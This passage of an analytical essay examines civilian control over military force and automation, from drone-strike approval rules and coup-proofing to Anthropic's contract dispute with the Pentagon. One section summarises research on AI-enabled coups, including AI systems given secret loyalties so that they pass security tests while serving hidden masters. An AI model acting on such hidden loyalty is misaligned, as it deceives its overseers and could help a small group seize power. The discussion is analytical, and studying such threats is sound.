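The link gave Ford the final say, but the question reached him only because the pilot noticed the passengers, held fire and asked. The Pentagon had also refused to order attacks on every boat, in case the crew were aboard. Christopher Lamb, whose research is summarised in the Department of War's *Lessons Learned From 1975 Mayaguez Incident*, credits Defense Secretary James Schlesinger with saving the crew through this refusal. Ford considered it insubordination and later fired him. Subordinates could still stall despite the excellent link, and in this case stalling probably saved lives.

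Fast communication did not ensure that information reached the people who needed it. Ford sent Marines to assault the island, although the crew had already left. The Marines' commander expected about 20 irregular fighters. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated 150 to 200 troops with heavy weapons, but nobody told him. Forty-one Americans died in the operation, 23 of them in a helicopter crash during the preparations.

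### Who approves a drone strike?

Drone crews based in the United States already depend on a satellite link, and the video they watch can also reach Washington. Since 2013 presidents have repeatedly changed the rules on who must approve strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", the official term for conventional war zones.

| Rules | Who approved strikes |
|---|---|
| Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance, May 2013 | The president approved overall plans. Senior officials reviewed individual targets, and the president decided if they disagreed or if the target was American. |
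| Trump's first-term rules, 2017 | Mainly the heads of the agencies carrying out the strikes, or officials below them |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2022 | The president had to approve a suspect before officials added the name to the target list. |
| Trump's first-term rules, restored January 2025 | Commanders can strike without case-by-case approval from Washington. |

ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* describes the agency heads' role under the 2017 rules. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Biden's rules required presidential approval. They also required "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians, according to Kokotakis (2023). Trump rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025, and the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) lists his first-term rules as the policy in force. Air & Space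 Forces Magazine reported that the change gave commanders more freedom to order airstrikes. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive easing the limits further during a February 2025 meeting with commanders responsible for Africa.

The government has not published approval times under any of these rules. The best figure comes from a leaked Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, which The Intercept published in 2015. Presidential approval of a target took an average of 58 days. Obama approved whom to hunt but not when to attack, so the satellite link did little to speed up his part of the process. His officials spent those weeks working on intelligence and debating.

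Drone strikes averaged about one a day in the first three months of Trump's first term, up from one every 5.4 days under Obama, according to the Stimson Center's *New US Drone Policy*. By then Trump had exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from Obama's guidance, though he had not yet issued his own rules. Looser approval probably contributed to the increase, but American forces were also fighting harder in Yemen, and these averages don't show how much each contributed.

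Even the strict rules under Biden let commanders order a strike without White House permission if they could present it as self-defence. The United States justified almost all its strikes in Somalia as defence of the Somali government, according to *Trump Eases Restrictions on Airstrikes, Special Operations Raids*, published by Antiwar.com, which opposes such strikes.

Decisions on drone strikes moved from the president to commanders between 2022 and 2025, even though Washington's communications links to its drones did not get worse. Good links made presidential control possible, but each president chose how much control to exercise. Commanders who no longer need approval for each strike can also rely more on software to find targets without civilian officials noticing, because Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover software that only makes recommendations.

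### How far should civilians reach into operations?

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians should decide policy and leave military matters to a professional officer corps, which would stay out of politics in return. He called this "objective" control. On this view, Johnson should have decided whether to bomb North Vietnam and for what purpose, and left the bomb loads to General Moore.

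Eliot Cohen replied in *Supreme Command* (2002) that successful war leaders ignored this boundary. Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion all questioned their generals closely about operations and sometimes overruled them. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides should speak bluntly but the civilian has the last word. Operational details can have political consequences, as Ford's fishing boat did. But Cohen chose four exceptional leaders, and their success does not show that an average minister with a video feed would do as well.

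Under Huntington's division of labour, officers could regard software that selects targets as a technical matter, like the choice of a bomb. A leader who followed Cohen would ask how the software distinguishes soldiers from farmers, and what evidence there is that it does so correctly.

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver focuses on how civilians monitor and punish officers, and less on who has better judgement. He argues that civilians have "a right to be wrong" because voters can remove them. He thinks officers resisted civilians more in the 1990s, despite close monitoring, partly because they doubted that President Bill Clinton would punish them. Better communications therefore help little if civilian leaders will not act on what they learn.

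Lamb reviewed American operations since the Second World War and concluded that too little oversight had done far more harm than too much, although many officers blame defeat in Vietnam on civilian micromanagement. He argues that leaders should override subordinates when their wider view shows that the whole mission is at risk, but not merely because they would have done the job differently. HistoryNet calls excessive civilian involvement in Vietnam a popular myth and says the real problem was that Johnson shut senior officers out of decisions.

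In *The JCS 94-Target List*, Kamps defends the officers, arguing that the Joint Chiefs had a professional and potentially effective plan for bombing 94 targets, which Johnson never used for political reasons. Nobody can know whether it would have worked. The target records fit part of each account. Most flights in 1966 did not go to targets that Johnson had approved, but that year his refusals kept aircraft away from most of the targets on the Joint Chiefs' list. By late August 1967 he had authorised most of the targets they recommended. Johnson exaggerated his control over ordinary missions, but he was able to delay escalation.

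### Jamming and two ways round it

Most small attack drones in Ukraine send video to an operator by radio and receive steering commands in return. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes how jammers drown out these signals and how operators respond by changing frequency or exploiting brief gaps. If the link fails in the last seconds before impact, a drone without its own guidance will probably miss.

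One answer to jamming is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers cannot block it, so the operator keeps control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and is separate from the drone branch, so the national share may differ. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company sells reels in Russia with up to 100 kilometres of fibre.

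The other answer is to put guidance on the drone itself. This can mean several things:

- **Navigation.** Russia's long-range Geran drones can find their way by comparing the ground with stored images, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. This makes them less dependent on satellite signals, which Ukraine can jam. It does not mean that they choose what to attack.
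- **Final approach.** An operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone follows it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A person still chooses the target.
- **Target selection.** The drone finds a target and attacks it without an operator, as Russia's V2U reportedly can.

Only automated target selection takes the choice of target away from people. There is no public figure for how often either side uses it, so its share cannot be compared with that of fibre-optic control. But the National Guard's shift to cables shows that jamming does not force armies to let machines choose targets. They can instead keep an operator in control by cable, or automate only the final approach.

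Fibre also has limits. The reel takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, and the cable can snag or break. It is no use to a drone flying 1,000 kilometres. Each cable also normally needs its own operator, so an army short of soldiers would still have a reason to automate even if nobody jammed its drones. A cable does keep a human in control, but that person is usually a soldier near the front rather than a civilian.

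### Can leaders govern through software?

Leaders could prepare for a broken link by programming their rules into the weapon before launch. A drone with reliable navigation would stay ten miles from Hanoi if programmed to do so. Software would not stall, as a reluctant general might, or treat advice to avoid populated areas as a ban, as an officer afraid for his career might. If the drone recorded each decision, civilians could check afterwards whether it had followed the rules. In this sense, software could extend civilian control to thousands of attacks that no president has time to consider.

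But software needs exact rules, and leaders rarely write them. Biden's standard of "near certainty" that a strike will not harm civilians does not specify a number. Suppose one engineer sets it at 95 per cent and another at 99 per cent. If the software's estimates are accurate and 1,000 strikes each just meet the standard, about 50 will harm civilians under the first setting and about 10 under the second. That choice is political, but a president might never learn that anyone had made it.

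A machine may also follow a rule exactly in a case that its author did not foresee. In 1975, Kissinger's preferred rule was to hit anything that left the island. Software applying that rule would have killed the crew that Ford was trying to rescue. Engineers could program a weapon to request instructions when it detects something unusual, but it would have to classify people huddled on a boat's bow as unusual, and it would need a working communications link.

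Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the weapon does when it loses communications. If it is set to break off, an enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it is set to attack, nobody can correct a mistake. A defence minister who understands and makes this choice keeps some control over attacks that no civilian will approve individually, whereas if the choice is hidden in a default setting, the engineer who wrote that setting has made it instead.

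## Do rulers who fear a coup avoid autonomous forces or want them?

A ruler who fears the army worries more about who controls a weapon than about whether it picks the right target. The ruler might refuse autonomous weapons because a few technicians could use them in a coup, or want them because they do not mutiny. There is very little direct evidence on which motive is stronger. The history of coup-proofing before AI suggests that most rulers would take the weapons, give them to loyal units first and divide control over them. These measures would make the weapons less useful in a foreign war but would not keep them out of service.

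### How rulers guard against their own armies

Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then seized power and ruled until he died in 2000. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examines how Asad, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family made coups much harder.

All three gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion. But trusted groups are often small. Asad's Alawite sect made up about 12 per cent of Syrians. Even if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered only 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order in an internal conflict can take 20 security personnel per 1,000 people, as it did in Northern Ireland. Foreign wars need far more. Quinlivan calculates that one division with 10,000 ordinary soldiers would take every man of that age from a community of more than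 70,000. The ruler therefore has to arm people outside the trusted group.

The usual protection against those people is a second army. It recruits from loyal groups, carries heavy weapons and reports to the ruler through its own chain of command. It only has to defeat disloyal units close enough to seize the capital, not the whole regular army. In the 1970s Saudi Arabia decided to station its regular army near the borders. It placed much of its National Guard, which recruits from tribes that had long supported the royal family, between the army and the capital.

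Rulers also have security agencies watch the army and one another. In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, Iraq's only security chief, came close to overthrowing the country's leaders. They learned the danger of relying on one agency and had several after that.

Researchers disagree about training. Quinlivan thinks rulers can benefit from technically skilled officers, who understand how many units a coup would need and how easily a conspirator might betray it. Talmadge (2011) finds in *Explaining Military Effectiveness* that rulers who fear coups restrict training and stop officers from sharing information. Both can be true of the same army, because a ruler can send officers to a staff college and still forbid the joint exercises in which brigades learn to move together.

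Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, reviews statistical studies of how well these methods work and finds mixed results. In one study, countries with larger paramilitary forces relative to their armies had fewer coup attempts, but the number of rival military organisations made no difference. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that the methods give rulers more time but leave the underlying risk high. Even a well-protected ruler may therefore want better protection.

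### What coup-proofing cost Iraq

Talmadge compared Iraq with Iran during their 1980–1988 war, and North with South Vietnam. She looked at how leaders handled promotions, training, command and information. When Iraq invaded Iran, Saddam was promoting officers mainly for loyalty and sometimes punishing those who fought well. He limited training, kept many decisions for himself and restricted communication between units.

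Iraq had more and better weapons than Iran, but by mid-1982 it had lost most of the land it had taken. Several years of stalemate followed. In 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, and around that time Saddam apparently decided that Iran threatened him more than his domestic enemies did. He began to promote, train and organise the Republican Guard for battle, and expanded it from one or two brigades to at least 25. In the first half of 1988 Iraqi forces won back almost all the territory they had lost in the previous five years.

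Other things helped Iraq, including chemical weapons and some American intelligence, but Iraq had used chemical weapons since 1983 without breaking the stalemate. Wealth and culture also don't easily explain differences within one army. South Vietnam's leaders managed their army's 1st Division much better than the rest, and Talmadge found that the division fought about as well as the North Vietnamese.

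Saddam took about six years to make the change, even though he was fighting a neighbour with three times Iraq's population. He also kept some protection against a coup. Quinlivan reports that when the Republican Guard first went to the front in 1980, one unit returned to protect the capital. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard to protect him from the regular Republican Guard. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) links Iraq's poor performance in 1991 and 2003 to a further change in what he feared. Foreign pressure loosened this brake only while he thought Iran was the greater danger.

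### Can a ruler be safe from a strong army?

An army strong enough to defend a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow that ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In the usual account, rulers keep their armies weak until a serious enemy appears, then strengthen them and accept a higher risk of a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think this account overlooks what happens after the coup. The general who seizes power must then face the same enemy. In a simplified version of their model, the general rebels when

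*p × w − c > b × w*

where *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, *w* the chance that the army then beats the enemy, *c* the cost of the coup, and *b* what a loyal general enjoys, as a share of what the ruler enjoys. Suppose that *p* is 0.75, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.2. Against a weak enemy that the army would beat three times in four, the general expects about 0.36 from a coup and 0.30 from loyalty, and rebels. Against an enemy that the army would beat only half the time, the figures are 0.175 and 0.20, and the general stays loyal.

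According to this argument, the ruler is in most danger when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the enemy will pay for a strong army, and a general who knows the enemy is weak can use that army for a coup.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, objects that an army can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by standing aside while protesters or rebels bring the ruler down. Egypt's generals declined to crush the protests of early 2011 and were governing the country within weeks. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so their officers have less reason to save the ruler. Paine thinks this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. He thinks dictators can count on such armies only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite, including the officers. Iran's revolutionary government posed that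 kind of threat to Saddam's regime, so his reforms fit Paine's exception as well as the usual account.

### Technicians, suppliers and hackers

These theories assume that a coup needs soldiers, but someone plotting to seize an automated force might need only the few people who could change its orders. A ruler who remembered Kzar would see the danger of giving one organisation that much power.

The methods that keep officers loyal may not work on software engineers. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting it. Engineers would be a third group, with different careers and grievances, and relatives appointed by the ruler may not know enough to supervise them.

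A foreign supplier is another risk, because the ruler may be unable to check whether the company that provides the updates, or its government, can switch the weapons off. The ruler could ask for the source code, but would then have to trust whoever read it.

Hackers need no position inside the state. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that as AI hacking skills spread, smaller groups will be able to disrupt important digital systems. Disrupting a system is easier than taking command of it, but a ruler guarded mostly by machines could be in trouble even if the machines just stopped working on the day of a coup.

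Rulers can limit these risks without refusing the weapons. The Saudi air force commonly restricted fuel on training flights, which limited how far its pilots could fly. A ruler could likewise lock up drones' ammunition, limit their range or give rival forces separate control networks. These measures would do harm in wartime, when those forces had to fight together. Iraq's army and Republican Guard coordinated so badly that, according to the army's chief of staff, the Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

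### Soldiers who cannot refuse

The opposite prediction is that rulers who fear a coup will be eager to buy autonomous weapons. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd because they have relatives in it or hope for a job under the next government, and neither reason applies to a machine. If Paine is right that rulers mainly fear officers who stand aside, this difference is a large part of the attraction. Rulers might then want autonomous weapons more for use at home than against foreign armies.

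Machines could also ease the shortage of trusted people. If automation halved the number of ordinary soldiers a division needed, a community of about 36,000 people could fill it, rather than one of about 72,000. A ruler from a small sect or tribe would gain more from this than one who could safely recruit from the whole population.

Powell (2017) argues in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that rulers at high risk of a coup hesitate to send their best loyal units against rebels, which makes rebellion more likely. Such a ruler could also send armed machines to the provinces and keep the loyal units at home, or send the loyal units and keep the machines at home as guards.

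Rulers have looked for such substitutes before. Sudduth describes a study by Brown and colleagues, covering 1970 to 2001, which found that leaders who had weakened their armies through coup-proofing compensated with alliances and weapons of mass destruction. Autonomous weapons could serve the same purpose if a few loyal people can run them. But if the weapons need thousands of skilled maintainers and frequent joint exercises, rulers would again need the kind of army they were trying to avoid.

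Machines would also obey a disloyal commander. In early 1984 Asad was ill, and his brother Rifaat, who commanded four brigades in and around Damascus, seemed ready to take over. Units loyal to Asad confronted Rifaat's for about a month. The religious leaders of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's force, and he eventually backed down. They could not have persuaded drones to desert, and an automated force would have stayed with whoever controlled it, who might have been Rifaat.

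The way rulers have distributed other new weapons suggests how they might distribute autonomous ones. Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its T-62s to the brigades that led the attack, while Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two armoured divisions held in reserve and used older tanks for the first assault. A ruler who followed Syria's example would probably give the best autonomous weapons to guard units too. The weapons would then enter service quickly, but the units facing the foreign enemy would wait years for them.

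### Coups with hardly any accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the idea much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

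Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them, and would no longer need human supporters. The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that military robots might pass security tests and still serve somebody else. Senior officials or company leaders could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to build an advantage. Sitting rulers would welcome robot soldiers loyal only to them, but would have to worry that the robots were secretly loyal to their designers.

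The argument is open to several objections:

- **Machines still depend on people.** Someone has to deliver fuel and ammunition and make repairs, and those people can refuse. This objection weakens as machines take over supply and maintenance too.
- **Seizing buildings is not governing.** Quinlivan, drawing on Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, notes that a coup succeeds only if the rest of the government and the population quickly accept it. Davidson and colleagues could answer that AI would also do the civil servants' work, but then the plotters would need control of far more than the weapons.
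- **Other people will have AI as well.** Rival agencies could use it to detect a plot or defend themselves. How much this helps depends on how far ahead the plotters' systems are.
- **Designers could build in limits.** A robot that refused to fire on a parliament would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But a ruler planning to use robots against a parliament would not order that model.

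These objections make a coup by a handful of people look harder, but they do less to rule out a gradual one. A president could automate one guard unit at a time, with a plausible military reason each time, and depend on slightly fewer people after every step.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of advanced systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers, which resembles coup-proofing because no single supplier could then control everything. Whether this protected a dictator or a constitutional government would depend on who chose the suppliers and who could overrule them.

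### An invented example

Suppose a ruler falls if the country loses a war or a coup succeeds, and the two risks are independent. The ruler can choose a strong army, a coup-proofed army or an automated one. The figures are invented.

| Army | Risk of foreign defeat | Risk of a coup | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 25% | 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% |
| Coup-proofed | 20% | 5% | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |
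| Automated | 10% | 5% | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |

The automated army gives the ruler the highest chance of survival in the table, but the table leaves out the risk that somebody captures the army's software. If that risk is *q*, the ruler survives with probability 0.855 × (1 − *q*). This is higher than the coup-proofed army's 76 per cent only if *q* is below about 11 per cent.

After decades in power, a dictator knows a good deal about which colonels to watch, but may have no idea whether *q*, the risk from the software, is 2 per cent or 30. A cautious ruler could therefore reasonably reject the automated army even if it would have been safer.

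If a stronger foreign enemy doubles the risk of defeat for every army, the ruler's chance of survival falls to 60 per cent with the strong army, 57 per cent with the coup-proofed one and 76 per cent with the automated one. The strong army now gives the ruler better odds than the coup-proofed one, which is roughly what Saddam concluded around 1986. The automated army remains the best choice until *q* reaches about 21 per cent, so the ruler should tolerate nearly twice as much risk from captured software as before.

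Two of the example's assumptions favour automation. The first is that the automated army fights as well as the strong one, but weapons software needs realistic tests and honest reports of failure, which a coup-proofed army is bad at producing. If the automated army's risk of defeat were 15 per cent instead of 10, the ruler could accept a capture risk of only about 6 per cent. The second is that the risks of defeat and capture are independent, which they may not be, because a foreign enemy at war would have good reason to try to capture the software.

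### What drones and surveillance can show

Existing statistics cannot settle the question because they end before armed forces had much modern AI to buy. Powell's data end in 2011, and the data in *The Myth of Coup-proofing* end in 2013. A proper test would compare rulers with similar budgets and foreign enemies but different risks of a coup, to find out which of them acquired autonomous weapons and on what terms.

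Armed drones offer some indirect evidence. A coup-fearing ruler who gives them to the presidential guard, or keeps their control stations away from the regular army, shows whom he or she trusts with a new weapon that concentrates force. But most large armed drones have human pilots, who can refuse an order or join a plot, so buying them does not show that a ruler would trust software to choose targets. It also does not show that fear of a coup motivated the purchase, since a secure government might buy the same aircraft to fight rebels.

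Surveillance systems are closer to the daily work of coup-proofing. Software that searches officers' calls and movements for signs of a plot does some of what informers did for Asad and Saddam. Rulers who buy it evidently accept machines that help protect them. Letting the software direct armed machines would be a much larger step, because surveillance software alone cannot arrest anyone, and if it fails, the ruler still has human guards.

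The most useful evidence would be about control, such as who can activate a weapon, whether rival agencies hold separate codes, and whether a foreign supplier can still access the software after delivery. A ruler who bought autonomous weapons but required two mutually hostile agencies to approve each use would both want the weapons and fear them, and a count of purchases would miss the fear.

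## Do democracies and autocracies delegate differently?

There is no good evidence that democracies and autocracies differ in how many military decisions they hand to machines. Non-democracies became much more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones after 2010, but mainly because China would sell to them, and people steer most of those drones remotely. The brakes on automation do differ between the two. In 2026 an American company, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous warfare and then took the government to court, which a Chinese company could hardly do. Anthropic lost its military business because it refused, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

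### Reasons to want machines and reasons to wait

Autocrats often distrust their officers. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Michael Horowitz argued that this distrust could make autocrats keen on weapons that need fewer people. He also warned that a debate focused on rich democracies might miss important trends.

Democracies have a different motive, since voters dislike losing soldiers. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Jonathan Caverley argues that voters also have a financial motive. If a drone programme costs $100 per taxpayer on average, but the rich pay most of the tax, a typical voter might pay only $40 and will therefore tend to prefer expensive equipment to a larger army. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* expects drones to make democracies in particular more willing to attack suspected militants, because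 no pilot is at risk. It also suggests that authoritarian governments could use drones for domestic control.

These motives overlap more than the theories suggest. When Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country, and the government has since relied mostly on large bonuses to attract volunteers. Evidently, losing soldiers can be politically damaging for an autocrat too. Wealth also complicates the comparison, because soldiers cost more in rich countries, and most rich countries are democracies.

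Voters, courts and legislatures can slow military automation in a democracy. German defence ministers wanted armed drones for about a decade. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then in the governing coalition, refused to arm the Heron TP drones that Germany had leased from Israel two years earlier. Parliamentary committees approved the missiles in April 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the invasion was not the only reason, because a new coalition had agreed in November 2021 to arm the drones. Parliament delayed the arming of a remotely piloted aircraft, and nobody was proposing to let it choose targets.

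Public opinion may be a weak brake on autonomous weapons. In survey experiments that Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were more willing to develop such weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

An autocratic party that wants the final say on every use of force may not want a machine that could start a fight the party's leaders did not order.

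### Who buys armed drones?

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and tested whether security threats, type of government and technological capacity predicted which countries acquired them. Countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries got the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. This pattern fits explanations based on casualty-averse voters and on distrustful dictators equally well, but the study did not observe either motive directly.

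A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), followed countries from 1994 to 2019. It found that non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones from 2011 onward, but that type of government had no significant effect before then. Countries that wanted more international status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. All three were democracies, but three cases are too few to establish much about who acquires drones. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones from 2011 to 2019, according to Majalla's version of the article. Nine of the 11 countries that bought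 them from China were non-democracies.

The researchers attribute this change to supply. The United States restricted its drone exports under a 1987 agreement on missile technology, which China never formally joined. Suppose 20 democracies and 20 autocracies want armed drones equally badly. If the United States sells to two of the democracies and China sells to 14 of the autocracies, the autocracies will be seven times as likely to own them. The real figures may therefore reflect exporters' policies more than dictators' views of their officers.

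Owning armed drones is also a poor measure of delegation, because most have remote pilots. Counting the countries that own them can miss weapons that choose their own targets. Israel sold China the radar-hunting Harpy in the 1990s, yet China is missing from the list of countries with armed drones before 2011.

A better test would compare which weapons each country allows to select targets, but governments keep much of that secret, and statistical work on regime type seems to have gone no further than counting drones. The Harpy is hard to fit into any simple theory, since a democracy under severe threat built it and then sold it to an autocracy.

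### The Party's army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, whereas most armies belong to the state. Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. In regiments and larger units, a commander shares leadership with a political commissar, an officer responsible for loyalty, personnel and morale. Party committees make the major decisions. In an emergency, the senior officers may act first but must report to the committee afterwards.

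This arrangement could slow delegation, because a committee cannot debate an attack that software completes in seconds. It could also encourage delegation, because a committee could approve the software's rules before a battle and keep more influence over what happens than it would by trusting a distant captain.

The Chinese Communist Party has reason to doubt the competence of some of its commanders. Since about 2015 Chinese military media have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that recommends decisions could make up for these weaknesses. It could also let a headquarters see more of what commanders are doing and give them more detailed orders. Authority would then move upwards within the PLA, but people would still make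 the final decision.

Chinese military writers disagree about how much to delegate to machines. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania described some PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human decisions and others who wanted people to stay in command. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University examined 59 Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the writers worried that military AI would be unreliable, short of good data and easy for an enemy to deceive. These worries are unrelated to the Party, and American officers share them.

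China's diplomatic position restricts very little. In 2018 it told UN talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, that killed indiscriminately and that could evolve beyond human expectations, so the ban would not apply to any drone that could be switched off. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is clearer, but it doesn't cover other weapons.

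### What China has fielded

Doctrine is a poor guide to what Chinese units let machines do. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues, identified 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020, many of them for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and logistics. The contracts show what the PLA wanted to buy, but some of the products may never have worked.

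Public displays are just as hard to interpret. In May 2024, Chinese troops exercising in Cambodia displayed a remote-controlled robot dog with a rifle on its back. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included large uncrewed combat aircraft and submarines. Neither display showed whether the PLA would let such machines choose targets in a war. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so its systems have no combat record to check, unlike American Patriot batteries.

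### The purges

Xi has removed most of the officers he chose to run the armed forces. The Central Military Commission had seven members when the Party appointed it in October 2022. Five of them had fallen by January 2026:

- Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his post in October 2023, and the Party expelled him in 2024.
- Miao Hua, who ran the PLA's political work and therefore its commissars, was suspended in November 2024.
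- He Weidong, a vice-chairman, was expelled along with Miao and seven other senior officers in October 2025.
- Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, came under investigation in January 2026.

That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the head of the PLA's anti-corruption body. The official charges mostly concerned corruption, but the PLA's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the chairman's authority over the armed forces.

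If Horowitz is right, a leader who trusts so few generals should be eager to automate. Miao's removal strengthens the argument because it suggests that Xi no longer trusted the man in charge of checking other officers' loyalty. But no public evidence links the purges to any decision to automate, and China was investing heavily in military AI before most of the purges.

The purges may have unintentionally slowed automation. Li and Zhang Youxia had each run the department that buys the PLA's weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported in December 2025 that the arms revenues of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, as corruption allegations led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts. Revenue at Norinco, China's main maker of land weapons, fell by 31 per cent. These figures cover all kinds of weapons, so they do not show how much the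 purges delayed autonomous ones. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may also be slow to sign for an unproven system or to report that it has failed.

### Russia after the Wagner mutiny

In June 2023 Russia's Wagner mercenary group mutinied, seizing a military headquarters in Rostov and sending a column towards Moscow. Few soldiers tried to stop it. President Vladimir Putin responded with ordinary coup-proofing rather than by replacing soldiers with machines. Within weeks he signed a law allowing the National Guard, under his former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov, to have heavy weapons.

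Russia has sent drones such as the V2U, which can reportedly choose targets, to the front, and has since given drones their own branch of the armed forces. Ukraine, a democracy, is also automating its drones. Both armies face jamming and a shortage of soldiers, and these pressures explain the automation better than their political systems do. Small attack drones spread along a front hundreds of kilometres from Moscow are also of little use in a coup, so Putin's tolerance of them does not show that he would accept autonomous weapons near the Kremlin.

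### Anthropic's two limits

American defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

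These limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

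Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the court's account, which neither side disputes, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, as though it were indispensable.

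Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In June, Trump's memorandum on AI and national security made the Pentagon's position a general policy of ending contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use.

The government had a serious argument. Anthropic's limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews, so a private company was withholding something civilian leaders had decided to allow. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

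Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He disputed whether his company had to supply a product for a use it considered unsafe. There would have been little dispute if the Pentagon had simply bought another model.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the supply chain labels in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the law at issue in her case. The Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling did not oblige anyone to keep using Claude.

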